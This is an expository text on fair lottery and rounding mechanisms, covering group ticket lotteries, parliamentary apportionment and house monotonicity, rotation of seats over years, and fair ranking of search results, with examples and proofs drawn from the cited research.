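To avoid wasting tickets, many organisers skip to the next group that fits instead of ending the lottery while tickets remain. In the running example, the single person then always wins, because one couple takes two tickets and the other cannot use the third. Each couple has a chance of 1/2. With 2r − 1 tickets and m − 1 couples, the single person still always wins, while each couple's chance is (r − 1)/(m − 1). This approaches zero as more couples apply, so skipping has no fairness guarantee, however small κ is.

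The effect is milder in the McNeil River example of Arbiv and Aumann, with five couples, two families of five and ten places:

| Rule | Each couple | Each family | Places filled on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, stopping | 0.46 | 0.38 | 8.4 |
| Random order, skipping | 0.55 | 0.38 | 9.3 |
| Coin flip between all couples and both families | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 |

Skipping raises the couples' chances without lowering the families'. More generally, for any given order, everyone who wins under the stopping rule also wins under skipping. The case for stopping is therefore fairness between groups of different sizes.

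The stopping rule also protects against false reports. Suppose a couple and four parties of three apply for three tickets. Under either rule, a couple that registers honestly wins only if it comes first, with probability 1/5. If the partners register separately and the organiser skips parties that don't fit, both partners get tickets whenever either comes first, because the two remaining tickets are too few for a party of three. This raises the couple's chance to 2/6, and with many parties of three, registering separately nearly doubles it. Under the stopping rule, the lottery ends if a party of three comes up between the partners, so the second partner gets no ticket.

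### Orders with exactly equal chances

The Group Lottery favours small groups because it makes all orders equally likely. An organiser can correct this by changing the probabilities of the orders. In the running example, the organiser can place the single person last with probability 1/2, and otherwise first or second, while treating the couples alike. The single person loses only when last, so everyone's chance is 1/2. The organiser can achieve this with just two orders, by tossing a coin between "single, A, B" and its reverse. This uses 2.5 tickets on average, the most that any lottery with equal chances can use here.

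Such a correction always exists, by an elementary argument. If no group is larger than k and there are more people than tickets, some lottery over orders, combined with the stopping rule, gives every group exactly the same chance.

The outcome of each order can be written as a point with a 1 for each winning group and a 0 for each losing one. Lotteries over orders produce all mixtures of these points, and equal chances correspond to the line of points (p, p, …, p). If the line missed the set of mixtures, a hyperplane would separate the two. Its coefficients would give each group g a weight y_g such that the winners' weights have a positive sum for every order. The weighted sum p(y₁ + … + y_m) would be zero everywhere on the line, so the weights of all the groups would sum to zero.

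If the groups are served from the lowest weight to the highest, the winners under the stopping rule are the first j groups, for some j. The average of the j lowest weights cannot exceed the average of all the weights, which is zero, so the winners' weights sum to zero or less. This contradicts the choice of weights.

The argument relies on the stopping rule, because an organiser who skips groups may serve others further down the list. In the running example with skipping, every order gives tickets to the single person and exactly one couple, so no lottery over orders can give the single person and the couples equal chances.

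Each order leaves at most s − 1 tickets unused, so the common chance p is between (k − s + 1)/n and k/n, and efficiency is at least 1 − κ. This matches the guarantee of the Fair Group Lottery without setting tickets aside or using the theorem of Nguyen, Peivandi and Vohra. The common chance can depend on what groups report, so truthful reporting is no longer exactly a dominant strategy. But a false report cannot reduce the number of people who register, so it cannot raise a group's chance above k/n, which is at most 1/(1 − κ) times the group's chance under truthful reporting.

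*Greedy Allocations and Equitable Matchings* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2022) uses hyperplanes and greedy orders in a similar way on a harder problem. A designer allocates several kinds of item to agents with limited capacity and wants to know which average allocations are achievable when the agents' types are random. An exact description is not feasible, but Valenzuela-Stookey finds necessary conditions that become sufficient once all the quantities are halved.

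An exactly fair lottery never needs more than m different orders. The orders' probabilities must satisfy m equations. One equation makes them sum to one, and the other m − 1 give each remaining group the same chance as the first. By the fact about corners that Dantzig used, some solution has at most m positive probabilities.

Sometimes only two orders are practical. Ma, MacRury and Stein (2025), in *Forward-backward Contention Resolution Schemes for Fair Rationing*, consider a food bank's van that visits towns along a fixed route. It can drive the route in reverse on half of the days at no extra cost, but a random order would require much more driving. Demand at each stop is random, and the driver may hold food back for later stops. If towns can use part of what they ask for, reversing the route on half of the days can secure every town at least 62.2 per cent of any service levels that some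 policy could achieve. The best possible guarantees are 50 per cent for a single direction and 63.2 per cent for a uniformly random order, so reversing the route gives most of the benefit of full randomness. For all-or-nothing demands, Ma and colleagues prove a guarantee of one third with two directions, compared with at most 31.9 per cent in a single direction, and show that no policy with two directions can guarantee more than 42.2 per cent.

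### Finding a fair lottery by simulation

The hyperplane argument does not say which orders to use, and there are m! of them. A simulation finds suitable ones:

1. Give every group a count of zero wins.
2. Put the groups in order from the fewest past wins to the most, breaking ties by a fixed list.
3. Apply the stopping rule, record the order, and add one to each winner's count.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds.
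5. Draw one of the T rounds at random and use its order for the real tickets.

A group's chance is its number of wins divided by T. To bound the differences, let d_g be group g's wins so far minus the average over all groups, and let D be the sum of the squares of these numbers. If j groups win a round, d_g rises by 1 − j/m for each winner and falls by j/m for each loser. Since the d_g sum to zero, D changes by

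2 × (the sum of d_g over the winners) + j(1 − j/m).

The winners are the j groups with the lowest d_g, so the first term is never positive. The second term is at most m/4, so after T rounds D is at most mT/4, and no d_g is further from zero than √(mT)/2. Dividing by T shows that every group's chance is within ½√(m/T) of the average. With 100 groups and a million rounds, the difference is at most half a percentage point.

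For equal chances, the error is much smaller. When the groups' counts are listed in increasing order, neighbouring counts never differ by more than one. They start out equal, and a single round can separate equal counts by at most one. A gap cannot then widen, because a group above it wins only in rounds in which every group below it also wins. The highest and lowest counts therefore differ by at most m − 1, and the chances by at most (m − 1)/T. For 100 groups and a million rounds, this is about a hundredth of a percentage point.

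Here are the first four rounds for the running example, with ties broken in the order single, A, B:

| Round | Order | Winners | Wins so far (single, A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single, A, B | Single and A | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | B, single, A | B and single | 2, 1, 1 |
| 3 | A, B, single | A | 2, 2, 1 |
| 4 | B, single, A | B and single | 3, 2, 2 |

After round 4, the single person is one win ahead of both couples, just as after round 2, so rounds 3 and 4 repeat from then on. Each group wins once in these two rounds, so choosing between the two rounds by coin toss is exactly fair. Such a repetition always occurs eventually, because the counts stay within m − 1 of one another, so only finitely many patterns of leads are possible. Between two occurrences of the same pattern, all groups win equally often. With many groups, the first repetition may take far too long, and the organiser then has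 to stop after a fixed number of rounds and accept a small error.

Engineers use a similar rule to schedule data. *Pathwise Performance of Debt Based Policies for Wireless Networks* (Singh, Hou and Kumar, 2013) describes an access point that must deliver a certain share of each client's packets on time. A client's "debt" is the number of deliveries it should have had by now minus the number it has had. Hou and others had already proved that serving clients in decreasing order of debt meets any set of targets that some policy can meet. Transmissions fail at random, so debts can keep growing, and Singh and colleagues bound their growth after t periods by a multiple of √(2t log log t). The simulated lottery has no random failures, which is why its counts stay close together.

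### Late tickets and withdrawals

Arnosti and Bonet prefer the Group Lottery partly because it always determines which group to call next. If more tickets become available, the organiser continues down the list from the group that did not fit. The result is the same as if all the tickets had been available from the start, so the guarantees hold for the larger supply. If a group withdraws, the remaining groups are still in uniformly random order.

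A random order that gives exactly equal chances is less robust to a change in supply. Suppose the running example has four tickets instead of three, and let q be the probability that the single person comes last. If the single person comes last, both couples win. Otherwise, the single person and one couple win, as before. The single person's chance is 1 − q with either supply, while each couple's chance rises from 1/2 to (1 + q)/2. Equal chances require q = 1/2 for three tickets and q = 1/3 for four, so no single distribution over orders is exactly fair for both.

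| Probability that the single person is last | Single person | Each couple, 3 tickets | Each couple, 4 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

A uniformly random order has q = 1/3. It is exactly fair for four tickets and has a fairness of 3/4 for three. The order designed for three tickets has a fairness of only 2/3 when a fourth is added. If the organiser knows that a fourth ticket will become available with probability θ, setting q = 1/(2 + θ) equalises the overall chances. The existence proof extends to any random supply, because the winners still come first in the order. But once the supply is known, some groups will have had better odds than others.

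Drawing a set of winners doesn't determine which group is next if another ticket arrives, but the organiser can hold a second draw. Suppose the first draw, for three tickets, picks one of four equally likely sets: the single person with couple A, the single person with couple B, A alone, or B alone. When a fourth ticket arrives, nobody can use it if the single person has already won. If only a couple has won, two tickets are available, and the organiser offers them to the other couple with probability 2/3 and to the single person otherwise. Everyone's overall chance is then 2/3. With the second draw, the lottery is exactly fair for both three and four tickets, which no order fixed in advance can achieve.

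When tickets arrive late, it is not always possible to use them and keep the groups' chances equal. Suppose a party of three and two couples apply for three tickets. Only one group can win, so if their chances are equal, each is at most 1/3. With four tickets from the start, a coin flip between the party and both couples would give every group a chance of 1/2. But if the fourth ticket arrives after a couple has won, only the other couple can use the two remaining tickets. The party's chance therefore stays at 1/3, while any use of the late ticket raises the couples' chances. Neither an order nor a second draw can prevent this unless the ticket is left unused. If an organiser expects the supply to change, the advantage of the uniform order is that it is nearly fair for every supply at once, as long as groups are small.

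In *Packing a Knapsack of Unknown Capacity*, Disser, Klimm and colleagues (2013) prove that if the organiser skips groups that do not fit, some fixed order always achieves at least half of the best possible value, whatever the supply turns out to be. If a group's value is its size, the share is at least 1/1.618, or about 62 per cent. Disser and colleagues note that there may be no constant guarantee if the organiser instead stops at the first group that does not fit. Suppose the only applicants are a single person and a party of 100. If the single person is first, 99 of 100 tickets go unused, and if the party is first, a supply of 99 goes to nobody. Stopping is therefore a poor choice when one group could take most of the supply.

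### When applicants state only a number

Many organisers do not want to collect and check names. In the *Individual Lottery*, each person asks for a number of tickets, and the organiser serves people in uniformly random order until the tickets run out. If too few tickets remain to fill the next person's request, that person gets the remainder. Versions of this lottery allocate Half Dome permits and cheap Broadway tickets.

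The number of tickets a person requests does not affect their place in the order, so they have no reason to request fewer than their group needs and lose nothing by requesting more. *Lotteries for Shared Experiences* describes an email in which the organiser of a Half Dome trip recommended applying for all six permits for this reason. Each member of a group can also apply separately, which gives large groups more chances to win and wastes tickets when several members win.

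In the running example, suppose each partner asks for two tickets and the single person asks for one. Each couple wins with probability 1/2 and the single person with probability 2/5. On average, only 2.4 of the three tickets go to successful people. If the single person also asks for two tickets, that person's chance stays at 2/5, but each couple's chance falls to 2/5.

Much worse cases are possible. Suppose one group of 1,000 and 99,000 single people apply for 10,000 tickets. Each member of the group asks for 1,000 tickets, so ten of them can exhaust the supply. A single person gets a ticket only if fewer than ten members of the group are ahead, which has probability at most 10/1,001, or about 1 per cent. The group is almost certain to win, usually several times over. On average, fewer than 2,000 tickets are useful to anyone. Arnosti and Bonet prove that both efficiency and fairness can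 be arbitrarily close to zero, even when κ is small and there are far more people than tickets.

Most organisers limit the size of a request. If no group is larger than the limit ℓ, efficiency and fairness are both at least 1/ℓ, and neither bound can be improved. With a limit of two, half the tickets are wasted if everybody comes alone but asks for two, and a couple with two entries can have nearly twice a single person's chance. If many groups are larger than the limit, each of them needs several winning members, and there is again no guarantee.

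The *Weighted Individual Lottery* keeps the same application form, but the organiser draws each successive person with probability inversely proportional to the number of tickets they requested. Four friends who each ask for four tickets have a total weight of 4 × 1/4 = 1, and so does a couple who each ask for two. If everyone asks for the true size of their group, every group not yet drawn is equally likely to be drawn next, as in the Group Lottery.

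The remaining difference is that two members of the same group may both win. In the running example, the single person's chance is 3/5 and each couple's is 1/2. After one partner has won, the other comes up next with probability 1/5 and takes the last ticket, which is then wasted. Such collisions are rare when tickets are scarce. Let α = k/n be the ratio of tickets to people, and let g(α) = (1 − e^(−α))/α, which is at least 1 − α/2. The guarantees of the lotteries based on orders are then:

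| Lottery | People report | Efficiency at least | Fairness at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group Lottery | Names | 1 − κ | 1 − 2κ |
| Exactly fair order | Names | 1 − κ | 1 |
| Individual Lottery | A number | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted Individual Lottery | A number | (1 − κ)g(α) | (1 − 2κ)g(α) |

At *Hamilton*, g(α) was above 0.99, so giving up names made almost no difference. For the Big Sur group draw, Arnosti and Bonet had to guess the number of people. They put the guarantees at 76 per cent for efficiency and 74 per cent for fairness, and expect the true figures to be much better.

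The proof compares three procedures that use the same random sequence of people, in which the same person can appear more than once. The first serves a person's group every time, even if it already has tickets. The second, the Weighted Individual Lottery, skips people who have already appeared. The third, the Group Lottery, skips anyone whose group has already appeared. Each skip leaves more tickets for the others, so a group's chance in the Weighted Individual Lottery lies between its chances under the other two procedures. The first procedure gives everyone a chance of at least (k/n)(1 − κ)g(α), and the Group Lottery gives everyone a chance of at most (k/n)(1 + κ). The two guarantees follow from these bounds.

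People are assumed to ask for the true size of their group. For groups of up to three, this is the only dominant strategy, but a larger group can sometimes gain by asking for less. We can see how by replacing the weighted draws with a procedure that produces the same random order. Each person gets an exponentially distributed waiting time with a mean equal to their request, and people are served from the shortest time to the longest. For any one group, the other applicants determine a deadline T, and the group succeeds if its members with waiting times below T have asked for enough tickets in total.

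Suppose each member of a group of four asks for four tickets. The group succeeds if at least one member's waiting time ends before the deadline T, so it fails with probability e^(−T). If each member asks for two tickets instead, the waiting times are shorter, but at least two of them must end before the deadline. With x = e^(−T/2), the probability of failure is x² when each member asks for four tickets and 4x³ − 3x⁴ when each asks for two. The second is smaller only if x is below 1/3, so asking for two helps only when the group would succeed with probability above 8/9 by honestly asking for four. In an example by Arnosti and Bonet, a group of four and at least 13 single people apply for tickets, and there is one ticket fewer than there are people. If the single people ask for one ticket each, the group does better when its members ask for two each, but its chance of success with honest requests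 is already above 92 per cent.

Popular lotteries have much lower odds of success. Arnosti and Bonet conjecture that honest requests are best whenever T is at most 1, which corresponds to a chance of success of at most 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. They prove this for all strategies whose success depends only on how many members beat the deadline, not on which ones. The proof does not cover cases such as a group of four asking for 3, 1, 1 and 1 tickets, where two members are enough only if one of them asked for three.

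## Orders in which every stretch is balanced

The Group Lottery requires an order that gives every group the same chance of a ticket. In other lists everyone gets a turn eventually, and fairness depends on when each turn comes. Suppose a university fills its posts one at a time and reserves half for applicants of category A, a third for B and a sixth for C. If it drew the category of each post independently with these probabilities, the shares would be right in the long run, but C could wait for decades. The university may want an order that keeps every category close to its share at all times and is otherwise random.

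### A table of categories and positions

Let category i have a share p_i of the positions, with shares that sum to one. The table has a row for each category and a column for each position, and every cell in row i contains p_i. The designer imposes two kinds of quota:

- Each position goes to exactly one category.
- For every category i and every t, the number of the first t positions that go to i is t × p_i, rounded up or down.

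The first kind of quota covers the columns, which are disjoint. The second kind covers the first cell of each row, its first two cells, its first three and so on. These sets are nested within a row and disjoint between rows, so the quotas form a bihierarchy. Since the table satisfies all the quotas, it is the average of a lottery over orders that also satisfy them. Each category has probability p_i of taking any given position, and in every order its running total stays less than one position away from its share.

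With shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and six positions, A is due exactly one of the first two positions, two of the first four and three of all six. It must therefore take one of positions 1 and 2, one of 3 and 4, and one of 5 and 6. B must take one of the first three positions and one of the last three, while C can come anywhere. Of the 60 ways to arrange three As, two Bs and a C, 16 meet these conditions. The designer can roll a die to choose among six of them:

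| Roll | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B | A | B | A |
| 2 | A | C | B | A | A | B |
| 3 | B | A | C | A | B | A |
| 4 | A | B | A | C | A | B |
| 5 | B | A | A | B | C | A |
| 6 | A | B | A | B | A | C |

Every column contains three As, two Bs and one C, so the probabilities are right at every position. No shorter list would work, because C must appear in each of the six positions with probability 1/6. Shuffling the six letters at random would give the same probabilities at each position, but A would be missing from the first three positions one time in twenty.

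For a long order, the designer can round the table step by step instead of listing outcomes. A's total after two positions is fixed at one, so if A's chance at position 1 rises, its chance at position 2 must fall by the same amount. B's chances can change by the opposite amounts. The shift can be up to 1/3 in either direction, so the first step is a fair coin toss that removes B from either position 1 or position 2.

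The quotas apply only to stretches that begin at the first position. A stretch that starts later is the difference between two of these, so a category's count there can differ from its share by almost two positions. If the designer rolls the die again for every six positions, C can come first in one set of six and last in the next, with ten positions in between.

No order with these shares can round them correctly in every stretch. Any two neighbouring positions would have to include exactly one A, so A would take all the odd positions or all the even ones. Any three neighbouring positions would have to include exactly one B, so the two Bs would be three places apart. One B would then be in an odd position and the other in an even one, so one of them would need a position already taken by A.

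### Adding seats to a parliament

The same construction solves an old problem in dividing parliamentary seats among states. In 1792 Alexander Hamilton proposed giving each state its proportional share rounded down, and giving the remaining seats to the states whose shares had the largest fractional parts. Using the 1880 census, the chief clerk of the US Census Office found that under this method Alabama would lose a seat if the House grew from 299 members to 300. A method is *house monotone* if no state loses a seat when the House grows.

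Geoffrey Grimmett proposed a randomised method for allocating seats to states in 2004. It lays the states end to end along a line in random order, giving each a length equal to its share of the seats, and starts the line at a random point between 0 and 1. Each state gets a seat for every whole number that falls within its stretch. Each state therefore receives its share rounded up or down, and exactly its share on average.

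Grimmett's method does not rule out the Alabama paradox. Gölz and colleagues give an example with four states with populations in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1 : 2. With two seats, the method may give each small state one. With three seats, each large state is due exactly one, so one of the small states loses its seat.

Drawing the seats one at a time is risky even if every outcome so far could be continued. In another of their examples, the states have 45, 25, 15 and 15 per cent of the population, and a lottery for three seats has these outcomes:

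| Probability | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The averages are exactly proportional. With four seats, state 2 is due exactly one seat and state 1 is due 1.8. After the last outcome, which has probability 0.25, the fourth seat must go to state 2, which leaves state 1 with one seat. After any other outcome, state 1 can have at most two seats. Its average is therefore at most 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 it is due.

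The table of categories and positions avoids both problems because it assigns all the seats together. The categories are now the states, and the positions are the first seat, the second seat and so on. A House of h members consists of the first h seats in the order. Each state's expected number of seats is proportional to its population, and its actual number is always its share rounded up or down. No state loses a seat when the House grows, because a larger House only adds seats to the end of the list. Once there are as many seats as people, every share is a whole number and the order can start again, so a finite table is enough for a House of any size.

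Gölz and colleagues proved this in 2022 using *cumulative rounding*, a more general method that rounds a series of tables. It copies the table once for each period and links the copies with extra entries that record whether each running total has so far been rounded up or down. Dependent rounding of the linked tables then keeps both the totals in each period and the running totals within their limits. For parliamentary seats, each period is one seat.

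The simpler table comes from Cembrano, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *New Combinatorial Insights for Monotone Apportionment*. They describe it as a flow through a network, in which each seat sends one unit to a state and each state carries its running total forward to the next seat. They also prove a converse, that for Houses no larger than the population, every lottery that is proportional on average, rounds each share correctly and is house monotone must be a decomposition of this table. A designer therefore chooses only among decompositions, and they leave open which further requirements the designer should add.

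A table with a column for every inhabitant would be enormous, and cumulative rounding takes time proportional to the square of the number of seats, so a designer would normally stop at the largest House anyone expects. But some orders cannot continue beyond that point, as with the two small states that held both seats. Cembrano and colleagues show that the designer can exclude such orders by extending the table by as many seats as the total population divided by that of the smallest state, rounded up. For states of similar size, this is close to the number of states.

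Randomisation cannot solve every problem of this kind. When populations change, it seems unreasonable for one state to lose a seat while another gains one unless the first has shrunk or the second has grown. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can always meet this condition and also round every state's share up or down to a whole number. Their proof divides ten seats among five states, one with a population of 824 and four with 44 each. The large state is due 8.24 seats, so it must get eight or nine.

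- If it gets nine, one small state has the tenth. Suppose that small state grows to 222. The large state is now due 6.99 seats and can have at most seven, while the growing state can have at most two. At least one seat must go to another small state, which gains it while the large state loses seats, although neither population has changed.
- If it gets eight, two small states have one seat each. Suppose the other two shrink to a population of 1. The large state is now due 9.02 seats and must have at least nine, so one of the two small states that kept their populations loses its seat to it.

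A lottery can only choose among deterministic methods, and all of them have this defect. Gölz and colleagues found a lottery that meets the condition on populations and is proportional on average. But for any one census, it is equivalent to drawing a state independently for each seat, so a state can end up with far more or far fewer seats than its share.

### Coalitions of parties

When the seats belong to political parties, voters may care about the total for several parties together. Suppose four parties are each due half a seat, and there are two seats. If a coin toss decides whether the seats go to parties 1 and 2 or to parties 3 and 4, the first pair wins both seats half the time. If parties 1 and 2 then rise to 0.51 each and the others fall to 0.49, a lottery could give the seats to 1 and 3 or to 2 and 4, with probability 0.49 each, and to 1 and 2 with probability 0.02. Each party's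 chance is still correct, but the first pair's chance of winning both seats has fallen from 50 per cent to 2 per cent, although both parties became stronger.

A method is *threshold monotone* if such reversals never happen. When no coalition member's share falls and no outsider's share rises, the coalition must be at least as likely as before to reach any given number of seats. Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Sampford Apportionment Satisfies Threshold Monotonicity*, prove that a method from survey sampling has this property, as Correa and others conjectured in 2024. The method first gives each party its share rounded down. Let r be the number of seats that remain, and f the fraction of a seat that a party is still due.

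1. Draw one party with probability proportional to f.
2. Draw r − 1 more, each with probability proportional to f/(1 − f), without removing the parties already drawn.
3. If all r parties are different, give each of them a seat. Otherwise start again.

The first draw uses different weights from the rest so that every party's chance of an extra seat is exactly f. If all the draws used f/(1 − f), parties with large fractions would win too often. In the example, each pair of parties is equally likely at first, so parties 1 and 2 win both seats with probability 16.7 per cent. After the change in their shares, this rises to 17.7 per cent.

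The guarantee does not extend to two coalitions at once. Suppose the shares of one coalition's members all rise and those of another's all fall, while the remaining parties' shares change in any way. Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki prove that with seven or more parties, no method that is proportional on average and rounds shares correctly can guarantee that at least one of the two coalitions' seat totals moves in the expected direction. Their theorem on Sampford's method also concerns a House of fixed size, so it addresses a different problem from cumulative rounding.

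### Taking turns over many years

Each of the European Union's 27 member states sends one commissioner to the European Commission. In 2009, Hubertus Buchstein and Michael Hein proposed reducing the number of commissioners to 15 and holding a weighted lottery every five years to decide which states could send one. They expected representation to even out over time. In a later simulation with independent lotteries, the chance that every state had sent a commissioner at least once reached 99 per cent only after 30 rounds, or 150 years.

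Gölz and colleagues show that cumulative rounding would guarantee this within 55 years. In the simulation, each of the smallest states had a chance of about 0.187 in each round, so its share grows by 2.06 over 11 rounds. Its actual total differs from its share by less than one at both the start and the end of this period, so the total must grow by more than 0.06. Because the total is a whole number, it must grow by at least one. A strictly weighted share would give the largest states more than one commissioner each, so the designer has to allow that or reduce their weights.

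Cumulative rounding can also keep both sides of an assignment balanced, for example when a university department assigns lecturers to courses every semester. The table has a cell for each combination of lecturer, course and semester. A lecturer's cells for one semester count towards the lecturer's running totals for that semester and all later ones, but not towards earlier totals, so the quotas on lecturers are nested or disjoint. The same is true of the quotas on courses, so the two sets of quotas form a bihierarchy. If a course should run in half of all semesters, it runs exactly once in every academic year. A lecturer with an average load of 1.5 courses teaches one course in one semester of each year and two in the other.

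The quotas no longer nest when running totals have to balance at two levels. Indian universities reserve teaching posts for several categories of applicants, and the rules apply both to the university and to its departments. A department's first three posts might be the first, fourth and ninth that the university fills. These overlap with the university's first four posts, but neither set contains the other. *Affirmative Action's Cumulative Fractional Assignments* (Evren and Khanna, 2021) proves an impossibility result for the procedure set out by India's Supreme Court and for the 2019 act meant to settle the dispute over it, both of which try to reserve posts at the two levels simultaneously. *Affirmative Action in Two Dimensions* (Evren and Khanna, 2023) treats the problem as apportionment over several periods, proposes another procedure and uses Indian recruitment advertisements to estimate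 its benefits.

### Rankings that are fair on average

On a job site, the positions are places in a list of search results, and the rows are individual candidates. Most early research on fair rankings limited each group's share of the top positions. Singh and Joachims instead set conditions on exposure, the average attention that candidates receive. They assume that the candidate in position j receives attention in proportion to 1/log₂(1 + j), a standard discount that gives the second position 63 per cent of the attention of the first. In their example, a search returns three men and three women, and a candidate's relevance is the share of employers who would be interested. The women's average relevance is only 0.03 lower than the men's, but a ranking by relevance puts all three below the men. The average man then receives 0.71 units of attention and the average woman 0.39.

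Their method chooses a doubly stochastic table P by linear programming. With u_i as the relevance of candidate i and v_j as the attention that position j receives, it maximises

Σ_i Σ_j u_i P_ij v_j,

subject to any fairness conditions that are linear in P. One such condition is that both groups receive the same average attention. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem then turns the table into a lottery over rankings. In the example, the lottery needs only two rankings, and the total falls by just 0.4 per cent.

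Equal attention can reduce a ranking's usefulness much more when the groups differ in relevance. If the women in the example were relevant to almost no employers, the condition would still require the same lottery. Singh and Joachims therefore also consider making attention proportional to each group's average relevance.

Conditions of this kind hold only on average. Suppose a search returns two men and two women, with two candidates on each page. If a coin toss decides whether the men or the women go on the first page, both groups get equal attention on average, but every employer sees a first page with only one sex. Singh and Joachims suggest fixing the draw for each user, so that the same search always returns the same ranking. The attention is then balanced only across employers, and an employer who repeats the search sees the same one-sex first page each time.

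### Limits that every ranking must meet

Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair*, require every ranking drawn to respect limits on groups. They also want each candidate to have a minimum chance of appearing on each page, because a fixed ranking can always put one candidate below another who is hardly more relevant. The first requirement concerns each outcome and the second concerns probabilities, so the designer needs a decomposition in which every ranking meets the group limits. It may not exist. In an example of theirs, candidates 1 and 2 belong to the same group, and at most one of them may appear in the first two positions:

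| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Candidate 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Candidate 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Candidate 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The group's four cells in the first two columns sum to 1, so the table satisfies the limit. If candidate 1 comes first, candidate 4 must come last, which puts candidate 2 second and candidate 3 third. If candidate 4 comes first, the ranking must be 4, 3, 1, 2. The only decomposition is therefore a fair coin toss between these two rankings. The first has both members of the group in the top two positions, and the second has neither.

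The table is a fractional corner of the set of tables that respect the limit. The quota covers candidates 1 and 2 in the first two positions. It fits neither the family of rows nor the family of columns, because the rows of these candidates continue into the third and fourth positions and the first two columns also include candidates 3 and 4. When each individual has a row, a limit on a group's first few positions covers parts of several rows. In the parliamentary table, each category is a single row, so such a limit lies within that row and the conflict doesn't arise.

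One might try to keep the table and make rankings that break the limits as rare as possible, but Gorantla and colleagues prove that finding the best such lottery is NP-hard. They give up control over exact positions instead. They divide the list into blocks, such as pages of search results, and decompose a table that has a column for each block:

1. Find the best table of candidates and positions by linear programming, with the group limits holding on average and every candidate having the required chance of appearing in each block.
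2. Add up each candidate's chances within each block.
3. Decompose the new table into assignments of candidates to blocks that all respect the group limits.
4. Draw one of these assignments, and sort the candidates in each block by relevance.

Step 3 always works because a limit on a group in a block now lies entirely within that block's column, just as a category quota lies within a school's capacity. The groups can also be nested, for example with one limit for women and another for black women. In the table with four candidates, each candidate has a 1/2 chance of being in the first two positions. The designer can toss a coin to put either candidates 1 and 3 or candidates 2 and 4 there, and both outcomes respect the limit.

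Other work on fair rankings limits the number of candidates from each group in the first t positions, for every t. If some ranking meets these limits exactly, a designer can use blocks of two positions to meet them to within one candidate per group. The designer counts that ranking's candidates from each group in positions 1 and 2, in positions 3 and 4, and so on, and uses these counts as the limits for the blocks. Every ranking drawn then has the same group totals as the original after each even position, and each group's total differs by at most one after each odd position.

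### What the blocks cost

The lottery preserves each candidate's chance of appearing in a block, but not in a given position. Suppose a list has two positions, and two candidates have relevance 1 while the others have 0. The table may put each relevant candidate in the first position half the time, for an expected value of 1. A decomposition into blocks may show both relevant candidates half the time and neither the other half, which lowers the expected value to 1/2 × (1 + 0.63), or about 0.815.

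With standard discounts and blocks of two, the loss is never worse than this. On average, the candidates in each block have the same total relevance before and after step 3. In the original table, none of them can receive more attention than the first position of the block offers. When the designer sorts them by relevance, the total is at least what they would produce if each received the block's average attention. For blocks of k positions, the lottery therefore achieves at least

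(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_k)/(k v₁)

of the best possible value. The first block is the worst case, because attention falls fastest at the top of the list.

If two groups must be equally represented, blocks of two with one candidate from each group are enough, and the factor is at least 0.81. The lower bound is 0.71 for blocks of three and 0.64 for blocks of four. The guarantee improves when candidates are similar. If the most relevant candidate is at most 10 per cent more relevant than the least relevant, blocks of two preserve at least 98 per cent of the value.

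Gorantla and colleagues tested the method on three data sets, each with two blocks. The first was synthetic and had a majority and a minority, with the minority's relevance lower by half on average. The second came from Google image searches for occupations in which over 80 per cent of the pictures showed the same sex. Its two groups were the pictures that fitted this stereotype and those that did not. The third consisted of rated chess players in four groups, by sex and by whether they were white. The last column below gives the value of the formula for the block size used.

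| Data | Items to choose from | Positions | Block size | Groups | Guaranteed share of best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 100 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 35% |
| Image searches | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 45% |
| Chess players | 400 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 49% |

The group limits ranged from equal representation in each block to no limit. Each relevance score was treated as an estimate with a normally distributed error, which gave the probability that an item deserved a place in each block. The item's minimum chance of being placed there was a fraction of that probability, and the fraction was fixed within each run but varied between runs.

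The new method met both requirements in every run. A greedy method that always returns the same ranking respected the group limits, but whenever individual chances were required, it fell short of them by at least 80 per cent on average. A method that Singh, Kempe and Joachims published in 2021 gave every item its required chance, but when the group limits were strict and were met only on average, it sometimes drew rankings that broke them. The value of the new method's rankings was at most 6 per cent lower than that of the other methods under the same requirements. With blocks this large, the formula allows a loss of half or more, so the worst case seems far from typical, at least for these three data sets.

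A search engine also has to produce its rankings quickly. It would need a new table for every query, and a decomposition for n documents can contain about n² rankings. *Learning to Re-rank with Constrained Meta-Optimal Transport* (Hoyos-Idrobo, 2023) argues that this is too slow to compute while the user waits and too large to store for every query. It proposes training one neural network to predict the tables, including those for new queries. The system then draws a ranking by adding random noise to the predicted scores and finding the best assignment of documents to positions. In tests on two standard collections of search queries, these rankings were about as fair and useful as those from separately optimised tables. However, they reproduce the target probabilities only approximately, and the fairness condition again holds only on average.
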